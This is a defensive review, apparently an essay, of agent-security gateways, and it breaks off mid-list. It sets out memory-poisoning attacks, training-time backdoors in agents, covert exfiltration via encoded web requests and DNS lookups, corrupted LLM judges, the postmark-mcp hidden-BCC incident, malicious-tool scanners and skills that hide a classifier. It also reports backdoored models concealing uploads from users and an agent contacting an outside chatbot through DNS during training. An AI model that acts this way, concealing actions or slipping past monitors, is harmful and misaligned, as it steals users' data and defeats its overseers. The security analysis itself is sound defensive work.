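Kodathala ranks three remedies for the bypass by strength. The weakest is to disable the runtime's own tools wherever they overlap with the gateway's. aiAuthZ includes a checker that reads the configuration files of common runtimes and reports an error if both sets of tools are active. In the OpenClaw test, the checker accepted a locked-down configuration and rejected one that kept the built-in tools. Kodathala advises running it automatically and repeatedly, because a check at installation will miss later changes.

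This remedy is easy to apply to an assistant that only handles tickets and email. But a coding agent needs a shell, so the developer would have to provide one through the gateway. The gateway would then receive the text of each command but no record of what the resulting scripts do. The checker also reads only settings, so it cannot confirm how the runtime behaves.

Locking outbound traffic is a stronger defence. The operator puts the agent on an internal network whose only route out is the gateway, and gives it no access to the host's files. A forgotten built-in tool can still run, but it can only send data out through the gateway. The operator doesn't need to know every tool in advance, because the lock also applies to scripts the agent writes during the task.

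The drawback is that all legitimate traffic needs a permitted route too. The developer's agent has to reach its model and download packages, and without a shared directory someone has to copy the repository in and the finished fix out. Kodathala does not measure how much work this prevents or delays. Data can also still leak through permitted destinations, such as ticket comments.

Kodathala's strongest remedy is a credential broker, a service that keeps passwords and keys on the gateway host. The agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has authorized the call. The broker works even if the operator has overlooked a path around the gateway, because a script that contacts the ticket system directly has no credential and the ticket system rejects it.

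Kodathala's conclusion that a tool which bypasses the gateway can reach no secret holds only for secrets that someone has moved to the broker. The password in the old test script would still work until somebody revoked it. The broker does not protect local files, because access to them requires no credential. It also needs the gateway to forward calls, so work stops if the gateway fails. The policy should restrict where placeholders may appear, because a gateway that replaced one in the body of an email would send out the secret.

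The broker suits the developer's ticket and email accounts, and the traffic lock covers most of what remains. She also needs a boundary monitor for her shared working directory, unless she stops sharing it.

### When the agent changes its own memory

Even if the gateway covers every path, some attacks consist of operations that the agent is allowed to perform. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on an agent's "self-state", the memory, instructions and configuration that it keeps in files and later reads to decide how to act. The agent has to update at least some of these files as part of its normal work.

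Suppose the planted line in the repository is an instruction for the developer's agent to record in its memory that build reports go to a certain outside address. The agent saves the note, which is a routine action, and in a later session it reads the instruction as its own note. The attacker then no longer needs the original document.

Chen and colleagues state the difficulty formally. Let π(x) be the information that a monitor receives about an operation x, such as the account, the file and the type of change. If an attack a and a legitimate update ℓ satisfy

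π(a) = π(ℓ),

then any rule based on that information alone must give both the same verdict. Mediating every operation does not help, because the monitor lacks the information to tell them apart.

To find out how much ordinary operating-system defences can do, the researchers ran on Linux a lightweight agent modelled on OpenClaw. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent's decisions, and they grouped the attacks into 23 combinations of target, method and size of change. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, the model wrote injected content that persisted. In the other 20, the researchers directly carried out operations such as deleting files or changing permissions. They also did 60 ordinary runs to measure false alarms, and in 32 of these the agent legitimately changed its own state.

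The first tests measured how well file protections blocked six ways of altering the main memory file. Making the file read-only while the agent's account still owned it stopped three. The agent could still replace the file, delete it, or restore its own write permission. Giving ownership to the administrator account stopped the agent from restoring the permission, but the agent could still replace or delete the file because those actions depend on rights over the directory. Three stronger controls (a flag that makes a file unchangeable, and the Linux security mechanisms AppArmor and Landlock) stopped all six, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

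Detection involved a similar trade-off:

| Detector | What it looks for | Attack runs flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change to the files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Unusual writes, judged by features such as size and timing | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

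AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent updated its own state, so its alarm means only that something changed. The decision tree raised far fewer false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks because the others did not involve the kind of write it measures.

Backups worked better, provided the agent could not reach them. With such copies, the researchers undid all eight attacks they tried. Copies under the agent's own account were useless once the attack had destroyed them too. Restoring a backup also discards any legitimate notes made since, and somebody has to work out which copy predates the attack.

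A gateway can still limit the damage from a poisoned memory, because its rule on recipients lets it block the email that the false note leads the agent to send. Configuration files are more worrying because if the agent can edit the file that disables the runtime's built-in tools, an injection could make it turn those tools back on, which would let it bypass the gateway again. The developer should deny the agent write access to that file. This is easier than protecting memory, because the agent rarely needs to change the file.

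For memory, Chen and colleagues suggest routing updates through a trusted service, allowing them only during a set phase of the work, or giving different kinds of state separate permissions. They did not test any of these. A trusted service would also need some way to judge whether a note is honest, because the file operation alone does not contain that information.

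## Does a gateway help if the model was corrupted in training?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker had to put instructions in front of the model while it worked. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a date or an ordinary phrase. The attacker's instructions are then already in the model. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the behaviour of such an agent as

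π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o, and π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise.

Here o is what the agent currently observes, t is the trigger, π\* is the normal way of choosing an action and π† is the attacker's way. The attacker wants π\* to work well, because people choose models for their performance.

Suppose the developer's provider serves a coding model that a third party has fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of a particular kind of work. The model scores well on coding tests, and nobody has planted anything in her repository. If the model has a backdoor, her gateways cannot detect or repair it, but they may still limit what the agent does as a result.

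### How a backdoor enters an agent

*BadAgent* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of a backdoor in an LLM agent. According to the summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), a string chosen by the attacker triggered harmful tool calls in a fine-tuned agent, whether the string appeared in the user's request or in something the agent read. The backdoor could survive later fine-tuning on trustworthy data, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026).

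Boisvert and colleagues asked where in the production of an agent an attacker could plant such behaviour. Developers usually fine-tune agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. The researchers tested three routes:

- Poisoned traces: the attacker supplies training data in which the trigger is sometimes followed by a harmful tool call.
- A backdoored base model: the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
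- A poisoned environment: many developers let a strong "teacher" agent work through websites and tools unattended, then train a cheaper "student" on its traces. An attacker who controls one of those pages or tools plants a prompt injection there. The teacher obeys, the trace records its action, and the student learns to do the same.

The third route requires no access to the training data. For example, the line planted in the developer's repository could affect agents other than her own if a teacher agent visited a public copy of it.

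The tests used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which agents use tools to serve simulated customers, and WebArena, in which agents operate websites. The harmful action was a call that sent the user's information to an attacker's server. Attack success is the share of tasks in which the agent made that call when the trigger was present.

| Route | Benchmark | Poisoned training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
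| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench | 100 samples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena | 454 samples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | τ-Bench | 50% in the base model, none afterwards | Above 90% |
| Backdoored base model | WebArena | 25% in the base model, none afterwards | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 200 samples (5%) | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 1,242 samples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

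In the last two rows, the trigger was the injection text itself, which the untrained student already obeyed in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Environment poisoning therefore turned an existing weakness into near-certain obedience, which is less surprising than teaching a model to react to a harmless phrase.

Models trained on directly poisoned traces completed about as many tasks as models trained on clean data, so a developer who compared their task scores would find nothing wrong.

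Researchers built all of these backdoors themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction by many agents. The experiments show that the separate steps work, but they don't measure how many published models have backdoors.

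### The number of poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues (2025) found that neither a larger model nor a larger set of clean data dilutes the poison. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor stopped the model from giving useful answers. The number of poisoned documents predicted the attack's success better than their share of the data, which was not predictive.

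The agent experiments gave broadly similar results. Greater size gave no protection when Boisvert and colleagues used 200 poisoned samples on τ-Bench. Attack success was about 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47% for a model with 3 billion.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately over 161 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Installation became common once there were about 1,000 poisoned examples.

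More clean data made the backdoor harder to notice. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misfired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones misfired that rarely.

The number of samples needed is therefore "near-constant" across model sizes only when the attack is the same. It varies a great deal between attacks. On τ-Bench, 100 samples were plenty, while WebArena needed 225 before the backdoor worked at all. None of these numbers is large for someone who publishes a fine-tuned model and controls all its training data.

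### Screening the data and retraining the model

Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned traces through four guardrail models, classifiers trained to flag harmful content. None flagged more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned traces. The model that flagged 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the harmless traces, because τ-Bench conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

Environment poisoning should have been easier to screen for, because the injection text is still in the trace. One classifier flagged 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples with no false alarms, but it missed more than 225. On τ-Bench, the best classifier would have left 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, and 100 had been enough in the earlier test. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the poor results to classifiers that judge inputs and outputs in isolation. Whether sending customer data to a server is legitimate or theft,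 for example, depends on the task.

They also tested Watch the Weights, a defence that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all harmless tasks on WebArena.

Ordinary retraining did not remove the backdoor either. Attack success on τ-Bench stayed above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean samples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent only for completing tasks raised its task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed attack success, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the training did not discourage the harmful response to it.

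Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate procedure on a model with 8 billion parameters. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger and proceeds in two steps:

1. Plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, in the hope of overwriting the unknown one.
2. Train the model to behave normally when the known trigger appears, in the hope that any remainder of the unknown backdoor goes too.

Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In many of the other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but now set off the action the defender had planted. The second step removed most of what was left. When the researchers trained the model to continue with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. It fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs when they trained the model to announce the trigger and decline.

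An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. In that case, the first step of the removal procedure erased only about 36% of them, although the full procedure still suppressed 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues also found traces of trigger recognition inside a model that no longer acted on the trigger.

The procedure looks much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger cannot directly check that it worked. The procedure also requires access to the model's parameters, which the developer's gateways do not have.

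### How a fixed policy limits the damage

A gateway can still limit the effects of a model it cannot repair. Let A be the set of effects that the policy allows, and let E(m) be the effects that the agent causes when model m drives it. If every effect has to pass the gateway, and the gateway's verdicts do not depend on m's good behaviour, then

E(m) ⊆ A for every model m.

The worst outcome is then the worst combination of effects in A, whether the model is honest, misled by an injection or backdoored. For example, the developer's tool gateway refuses an outside email address whether the model learned it in training or read it in a planted line. The guarantee covers her ticket and email systems, but not what the agent does with its shell inside the virtual machine.

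If a gateway checks where data comes from, its policy has to require a trusted origin, as KAIROS does. A policy that blocks only values copied from untrusted documents would let through an address that comes from the model's own parameters, because that address appears in none of those documents.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared fixed policies with other defences in a simulation of 13 tasks and 12 tools. The simulated model was fully compromised, so it always obeyed the attacker and tried every available variation of every attack in a library. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had done anything beyond the user's request. Each tool had a harm rating, such as 3 for writing a file and 9 for changing a configuration, and a leak of confidential data counted as 10. Ratings of 8 or more counted as severe.

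| Defence | Runs with an unauthorised action | Runs with a severe action | Average worst harm (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompt, marking of untrusted text and an attack detector | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Human review alone | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Simple checks on arguments | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 62% | 8% | 2.9 |
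| Permissions limited to the task, with a rule on confidential data | 23% | 0% | 0.7 |
| The same, with human review of riskier actions | 9% | 0% | 0.3 |

The defences in the first row were bound to fail this test, because they try to make the model less likely to obey and the test uses a model that always obeys. The comparison between fixed policies is more informative. Simple argument checks did no better than a list of permitted tools, because a model that keeps trying can rewrite a forbidden argument until it passes the check.

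Human review failed for a similar reason. A tired reviewer has a small chance of wrongly approving each request, so a model that keeps sending requests eventually gets one approved. When human review was the only defence, allowing one approval request per run and automatically refusing the rest cut severe actions from 100% to 17.3%.

The result of zero severe actions covers only the attacks in the library, excludes hidden communication channels, and assumes a complete policy. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm under the task-limited policy rose from 0.69 to 1.62. With a 40% chance, it rose to 3.21.

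Some of the human review in the last row starts only after the agent has read untrusted content. A backdoor triggered by a date doesn't need untrusted content, so that review might never start. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a complete failure to track untrusted content, the review's benefit disappeared and harm returned to 0.69.

The researchers also ran the tasks with two real models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Neither had a backdoor, so this part tested prompt injection. Under the task-limited policy, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger in 84%. The policy let through 1.3% and 7.7% respectively. Every attack that got through involved a false statement in a report the agent was allowed to write.

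On the larger model, marking untrusted text and running a detector stopped every attack, a better result than the policy achieved alone. Guardrails can therefore help when the model has not been corrupted. But the detector was the agent's own model with a different prompt, so a backdoor in that model could also affect the detector.

### An extra call that a monitor can catch

Pallakonda and colleagues' SilentCall attack is a fairly easy case for a gateway. The corrupted model behaves normally until the date in its context reaches 2026. From then on, it makes the tool call the user needs and adds another that uploads the user's credentials. The attack worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and under standard settings the model's replies never mentioned the upload. The base model, given the same upload in its context, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

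A user who reads only the agent's summary would therefore miss the theft. But the extra call has to reach the runtime before it can do anything, so a monitor there can inspect it.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect the attack. Someone who only runs the agent can use just one of them, a two-stage monitor. A small classifier rates each tool call, and a language model then decides whether the conversation justifies the calls rated critical. On 10,007 shell calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model kept detection at 100% and reduced false alarms to 1.73%. The average delay was 520 milliseconds per call.

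All the malicious calls were copies of one upload command, so the 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor recognises this command in different conversations. The false-alarm rate is more informative because it was measured on thousands of different legitimate commands. It was 1.73%, so an agent that makes 300 legitimate calls would have about five blocked.

The second method needs the model's parameters. Testers send the model ordinary requests at a high temperature, which makes its choices more random. At the highest temperature, the backdoored models produced the malicious call without the trigger in roughly 2% to 4% of trials, and a clean model never did in 12,000 trials. The testers already knew which call to look for, but a real tester would not.

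For the third method, the tester trains a clean model with the suspect model's training recipe and measures how far each model has moved from the base model. By the researchers' measure, the backdoored model had moved 2.2 times as far as the clean one at 4 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. A large model repository could run this test, but it would have to trust the publisher's description of the recipe.

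The fourth method compared scores on four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and safety. It failed to detect the backdoor because benchmarks measure average behaviour, and this backdoor has almost no effect until its trigger appears.

The two-stage monitor can help the developer only if it receives the call. Her agent would upload the credentials from the shell inside her virtual machine, so the command would never pass through her tool gateway. The monitor would have to inspect the model's replies at the model gateway or check commands before they reach the shell.

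### Data that leaves through ordinary traffic

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoor, Back-Reveal, whose activity resembles ordinary research. A natural combination of words from the user's field triggers it. The agent then reads stored details about the user from its memory tool and encodes them in the address of a web request to a server that poses as a source of documentation. Many agents may use both memory and web tools, and looking up a user's details before searching is often reasonable.

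The attack activated on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. The researchers also tested NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, two products that filter retrieved text. Both products let through about 99% of the attacker's replies when the replies contained only relevant information, and 86.7% and 81.2% respectively when the replies also steered the conversation towards more personal details.

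We can learn little from these results about a gateway that inspects outgoing requests, because both products examined only what came back. Zhang and Pei propose restricting requests to approved servers, flagging long encoded strings, and stopping an agent from combining private memory with unrestricted network access. They did not test these measures. Restricting requests to approved servers seems the most dependable, since an attacker can change an encoding more easily than get a server onto a company's approved list.

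They also estimate that a cooperative user would lose about 7.8 of 10 profile details over five turns of conversation. If the user were only half as likely to continue at each turn, the estimate falls to about 2.6.

Haryati and Zychlinski's Model-as-a-Trojan sends data out by a less conspicuous route. If a shell is available, the model's first reply issues a command that reads a secret from its environment and puts it into lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. A sandbox passes such lookups to its usual DNS server, which forwards them until they reach a server run by the owner of the name. The attacker owns the name, so they can read the secret even though the sandbox never connects to their machine.

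The researchers tested five tool-call formats under nine conditions, and the model behaved as its makers intended in all 45 combinations. It did nothing malicious when it had no shell, so a customer who tried it as a chatbot would see nothing wrong. It still carried out the attack in all 20 trials with explicit instructions against it in the system prompt. The secret also leaked from a container whose firewall blocked all traffic except DNS.

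A DNS server that answered only for approved names stopped the leak, and its log of refused lookups served as an alarm. Kodathala's recommended traffic lock therefore has to cover DNS as well as web traffic. This matters for uncorrupted models too. Haryati and Zychlinski describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which an agent without a backdoor used DNS during training to consult an outside chatbot.

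The developer's three possible checkpoints would receive different evidence of each attack:

| Attack | Model gateway | Tool gateway | Boundary monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentCall | An upload command next to the legitimate call | Nothing, because the shell runs in the virtual machine | An upload to an unfamiliar storage service |
| Back-Reveal | A memory lookup, then a web request with a long encoded string | Both calls, if it handles the memory and search tools | A request to what looks like a documentation site |
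| Model-as-a-Trojan | A shell command in the model's first reply | Nothing, because the shell runs in the virtual machine | A few name lookups, if it records DNS traffic |

The tool gateway still helps indirectly. Its credential broker keeps the ticket and email credentials out of the virtual machine, so neither SilentCall nor Model-as-a-Trojan could steal them there. Any other secret in the virtual machine, such as a key for a private package store, would remain exposed.

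### Harmful code in a permitted edit

The developer asked for a code change, so the agent needs permission to edit the repository. A backdoored model could fix the build and add a security flaw to the same file. The gateway would allow the edit because the agent is permitted to make it. Rules about recipients or network addresses wouldn't apply, and the damage would occur later, when the company runs the code.

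Some evidence suggests that training can hide this kind of behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that produced harmful text when a cue such as the stated year appeared and kept doing so after safety training. Aljumaily and colleagues encountered a related problem, false reports, in their experiments. They conclude that further argument checks cannot remove it, so someone has to judge the content of the reports.

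The developer could require a colleague to review the change and run security tests that the agent cannot edit. This would catch some flaws, but a flaw that resembles an ordinary programming mistake may pass both. The gateway would not catch bad advice from a backdoored model, just as it would not catch the earlier false report about a failing test.

### A corrupted judge inside the gateway

The bound E(m) ⊆ A assumes that the policy alone determines A. Several of the gateways described earlier also use a language model as a judge, which could itself have a backdoor. Son excludes this case from the kernel gateway's threat model because a maliciously trained judge would invalidate the gateway's central check. When Son tested the gateway without the judge, it let through most of the dangerous calls. A judge that approved everything whenever a trigger appeared would probably do similar damage.

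How much harm a corrupted judge can do depends on its powers. If it can only refuse calls that the policy allows, it can stop useful work but cannot enlarge A. If it can release deferred effects, as in KAIROS, and D is the set of those effects, the guarantee weakens to

E(m) ⊆ A ∪ D.

Explicit refusals still hold. An operator could restore the original bound by refusing everything in D, but this would reduce the number of completed tasks by the amount Hempel and colleagues measured.

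Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor also lets the judge clear calls that the classifier has rated critical. With a very small language model as the judge, the monitor mistakenly released two malicious uploads that the classifier had caught. A corrupted judge could release every malicious upload that the classifier catches.

Using the same model as agent and judge is particularly risky, because one trigger could affect both. A judge from a different publisher reduces that risk, unless both models are built on the same backdoored base model.

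### A dishonest provider

The tool gateway checks actions that the model proposes, but the provider receives the developer's data before the model proposes anything. To fix the build, the agent sends its provider the source code it has read, the results of its tool calls and the text of the ticket. Matsuoka points out that a hosted provider needs no backdoor to keep what its customers submit. The gateway can stop the agent from emailing the configuration file to a stranger, but if the agent has read the file, the provider already has its contents.

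A model gateway could remove known passwords from the text before forwarding it, and the credential broker keeps many of them out of the text. Neither can hide the source code from a model that has to repair it. The developer can limit the agent to the files it needs, but beyond that she has to either trust the provider or stop using it.

The company could run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware. It would no longer have to trust a provider with its code, but it would have to trust whoever trained and published the model. Matsuoka notes that a locally hosted model without network access cannot send data out by itself, even if its parameters contain a backdoor. But the developer's agent has to download packages and update tickets, so her company would still need to control those connections.

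## Does a gateway stop malicious tools, packages and skills?

The developer's company also relies on code that outsiders wrote for the agent to use, such as the ticket and email servers, the packages the build needs and any add-ons she installs. A gateway checks what the agent asks this code to do. It has much less control over what the code then does, because a tool server is an ordinary program with its own files, network access and credentials.

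### An email with one extra recipient

Suppose the email server is malicious, and the developer asks her agent to email a colleague a summary of the build failure:

1. The tool gateway fetches the server's list of tools. According to its description, the email tool sends a message to a recipient.
2. The model proposes a call with the colleague's address, a subject and the summary.
3. The gateway finds that the address belongs to the company, attaches the email credential and forwards the call.
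4. The server's code adds an attacker's address as a blind copy (BCC), which the other recipients cannot see, and hands the message to the email service.
5. The server replies that it has sent the message, which is true.

The gateway handled three things: the tool's description d, the arguments a and the result r. An honest server would have produced the same three. If v = (d, a, r) is everything the gateway receives about a call, then

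v(honest) = v(malicious),

so no rule based on v alone can tell the two servers apart, just as in Chen and colleagues' argument about memory updates. A language model acting as judge would receive the same v.

### The postmark-mcp case

This attack took place in September 2025. Postmark, an email service, publishes the code for its MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, a developer copied that code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to the developer's server. Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

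The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, and that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious software, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and the OSV entry followed a day later. The malicious version was therefore available for about eight days before the public warning.

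By The Hacker News's dates, the package was clean for two days, which doesn't fit the popular story that users had long trusted it before it began leaking their emails. Koi describes 15 flawless versions and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Its figure of 1,500 downloads a week is plausible for a package that was about ten days old, but it is not evidence of long use. Koi also estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, assuming that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use, each at a separate organisation that sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this estimate a guess, and it sells a product that blocks such packages.

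The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation, but copies that people had already installed could continue to forward email.

A reviewer who had approved version 1.0.15 would have been right about its code, but people usually approve a name, and the code behind that name can change. MCP users often start a local server with a command that names the package without a version, so the next restart may fetch a newer release and run it with the permissions granted to the old one. If a vendor hosts the tool server, it can replace the code at any time, and customers may not see a release at all.

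### What the tool gateway can restrict

The gateway can refuse to connect to any tool server the company has not approved, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent use an unknown one. But the list of approved servers has to identify them by more than their names. A list containing only the name "postmark-mcp" would have let the impostor through.

The gateway can also detect changed descriptions. When someone approves a server, the gateway stores a hash of each tool's name, description and argument format. It compares the hash every time it fetches the tool list and suspends the server if anything differs. Suppose a server passes review with a harmless description and later adds an instruction to read the user's private key before every request. The gateway would catch the change before the model read it. It would not catch an instruction that the reviewer missed at approval, or a change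 that affects only the server's code, such as the extra line in postmark-mcp.

A malicious server can plant instructions in the results it returns. The gateway could reduce the ticket server's replies to fixed fields, such as a ticket number and a status, but the agent would then lose the ticket's text, which it may need to understand the fault. If the gateway passes the text on and the model follows an instruction planted in it, the gateway still applies its policy to the model's later calls.

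Finally, the gateway can give each server only its own credential, preferably one that expires soon and permits few operations. A malicious ticket server then cannot send email. But a malicious email server can still misuse its permission to send email, because it needs that permission to work.

A check can catch the blind copy only if it runs after the server's code. The company could put a second checkpoint between the email server and the email service, keep the real credential there, and block every other route out of the server. This checkpoint would receive the finished message, including the hidden recipient, and could reject it. It would have to decrypt the request and parse the email service's format, so the company would need separate rules for each service. Restricting the server to approved destinations would probably not have been enough to stop postmark-mcp, because the blind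 copy leaves through the same email service as the legitimate message.

### Scanning tools before installation

Since the gateway cannot judge a server's code from its calls, a company might scan the server before approving it. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, tested Cisco's MCP Scanner on 31 real third-party servers that they had modified to imitate compromised packages. The scanner compared tool descriptions and argument formats with fixed text patterns, without using a language model. It flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a session would be malicious.

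The real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 16.3%, because some of the 1,140 sessions had a tampered server whose attack never ran. The researchers counted flags on these sessions as errors, but an operator would have wanted the warnings.

A more basic cause of the low detection rate is that 52 of the 82 malicious modifications left the server's list of tools unchanged, so no scanner that reads only the list can find them. A gateway that stores hashes of descriptions has the same limit and could react to at most 30 of the 82. The scanner missed some of the other modifications because its patterns match phrases from published attacks, and the researchers had worded theirs differently.

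A scanner that reads a tool's code has more information to use. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) built a large test for such scanners by having language models write malicious tools. A checking program ran each tool in a controlled environment to confirm that the attack worked. It rejected tools that were too similar in structure to earlier ones and sent the model the reason. This produced 1,300 tools, 100 for each of 13 malicious behaviours. With commercial models, a working tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average, and safety training did not prevent the models from writing the tools.

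Hu and colleagues then inserted the malicious code into 5,727 real tools, at points where it would always run. They also kept 1,147 repositories of unmodified tools to measure false alarms. The table shows how often each scanner detected four of the behaviours in the modified tools. The last column averages the published false-alarm rates for 11 categories of repository, weighted by size.

| Scanner | Sends files to the attacker | Searches for credentials | Poisons the agent's database | Takes over the graphics processor | Harmless repositories flagged |
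|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 87.3% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 70.0% | 62.8% |
| Semgrep | 40.1% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 17.3% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 51.0% | 33.1% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 37.7% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 80.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 64.2% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 38.2% | 36.1% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 92.5% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 78.5% | 65.6% |

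Bandit probably outperforms the other single scanners partly because it flags most harmless repositories too, as the last column shows. It would have flagged many of these tools before anyone added malicious code to them. The original 1,300 tools, which contain only the malicious function, support this explanation. Bandit detected 35% of those that send files to the attacker, compared with 87.3% after the researchers inserted the same kind of code into real tools. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code may also stand out more against ordinary code. Two of them inspected 200 harmless tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

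Cisco's scanner, by contrast, raised hardly any false alarms but missed every case of two of the four behaviours. It was also far better at detecting file theft than its result in King and colleagues' test would suggest. The two tests used different attacks and gave the scanner different input. Hu and colleagues describe a scanner that uses a language model to read the tool's code, whereas King and colleagues had it match fixed patterns against descriptions.

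When malicious tools are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one of 1,000 repositories were malicious, running all six scanners on them would produce about 655 false alarms for at most one real detection. Cisco's scanner alone would produce about six false alarms. A company that approves only a few servers could investigate those by hand, but it would have to accept that the scanner misses whole categories of attack. The company also cannot scan the code of a server that a vendor runs remotely, because it doesn't have that code.

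### Recording what a tool does

A company can also observe a tool while it runs. To study this, King and colleagues collected 4,047 agent sessions, each run in a fresh container. For each session, they recorded the agent's conversation, the list of tools and the system calls the tools made. Nearly half the sessions used the 31 third-party servers, and the rest covered other routes such as files, web pages, the agent's memory and the user's own prompt.

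They compared ten detectors from four families:

- boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of numbers
- larger models pretrained on such tables
- general language models prompted to judge a session
- small language models fine-tuned on the corpus.

Each detector received the application-level evidence, the kernel's record or both. The researchers rated each detector by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malicious session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1. In the harder test, they excluded a whole family of attacks from the training data and tested the detector on that family.

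Kernel evidence was useful by itself in this harder test, but seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 0.750 with kernel evidence and 0.850 with both. In an easier test, where the detectors had trained on other examples of the same attacks, the more useful kind of evidence depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied credentials into a log file, detectors averaged 0.976 with kernel evidence and 0.586 with application evidence, because the theft never appeared in the conversation. When an attacker planted instructions in a reference document, they averaged 0.906 with application evidence and 0.703 with kernel evidence.

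In that easier setting, XGBoost also found 92.2% of the attacks from tampered servers, with 3.8% false alarms. Training seems essential. The standard rules of Falco, the rule-based detector from Chen and colleagues' memory tests, flagged every session in the corpus, because ordinary agents also start shells and open system files.

The highest score in the harder test, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned language model that received only kernel evidence. That score depends partly on the laboratory setup, because the model had access to the network addresses and temporary file names in each session, and the attacks sent their data to a small set of reserved test addresses. When the researchers hid the addresses and file names during both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759. A real attacker can easily change addresses, so the lower score is probably a better guide to performance outside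 the laboratory.

These detectors would also fit poorly in a gateway. They classify a session only after it has ended, so they can report a theft but not prevent it. They need a sensor on the machine where the tool server runs, which a vendor is unlikely to allow on its own systems. They might well have missed postmark-mcp too, because adding a hidden recipient to an email only makes the encrypted message to the usual email service slightly longer at the kernel level, and the detectors do not read message contents.

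### A model hidden inside a skill

A skill is an installable package that equips an agent for a type of task, such as converting files. It contains code and settings, and sometimes a small model of its own. Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BADSKILL*, used that small model to hide the decision to attack:

1. The attacker publishes a working skill that includes a classifier.
2. When the agent uses the skill, the skill turns the user's request into a list of settings x, and the classifier computes a score p(x).
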